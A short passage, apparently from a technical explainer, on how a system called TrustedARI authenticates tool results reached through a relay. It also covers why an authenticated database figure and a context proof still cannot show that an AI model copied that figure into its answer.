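Tracing the words back requires separate evidence about the tool. TrustedARI can supply part of it, because it authenticates outside tools that an agent reaches through a relay, just as it authenticates model providers. With an authenticated tool result and a proof that covers the full context, an investigator could confirm that the database returned £34.00 and that the model received it and then wrote the same figure. This still wouldn't establish that the model copied the figure from the database result, since the same amount might also have appeared in Maria's message or an earlier turn.
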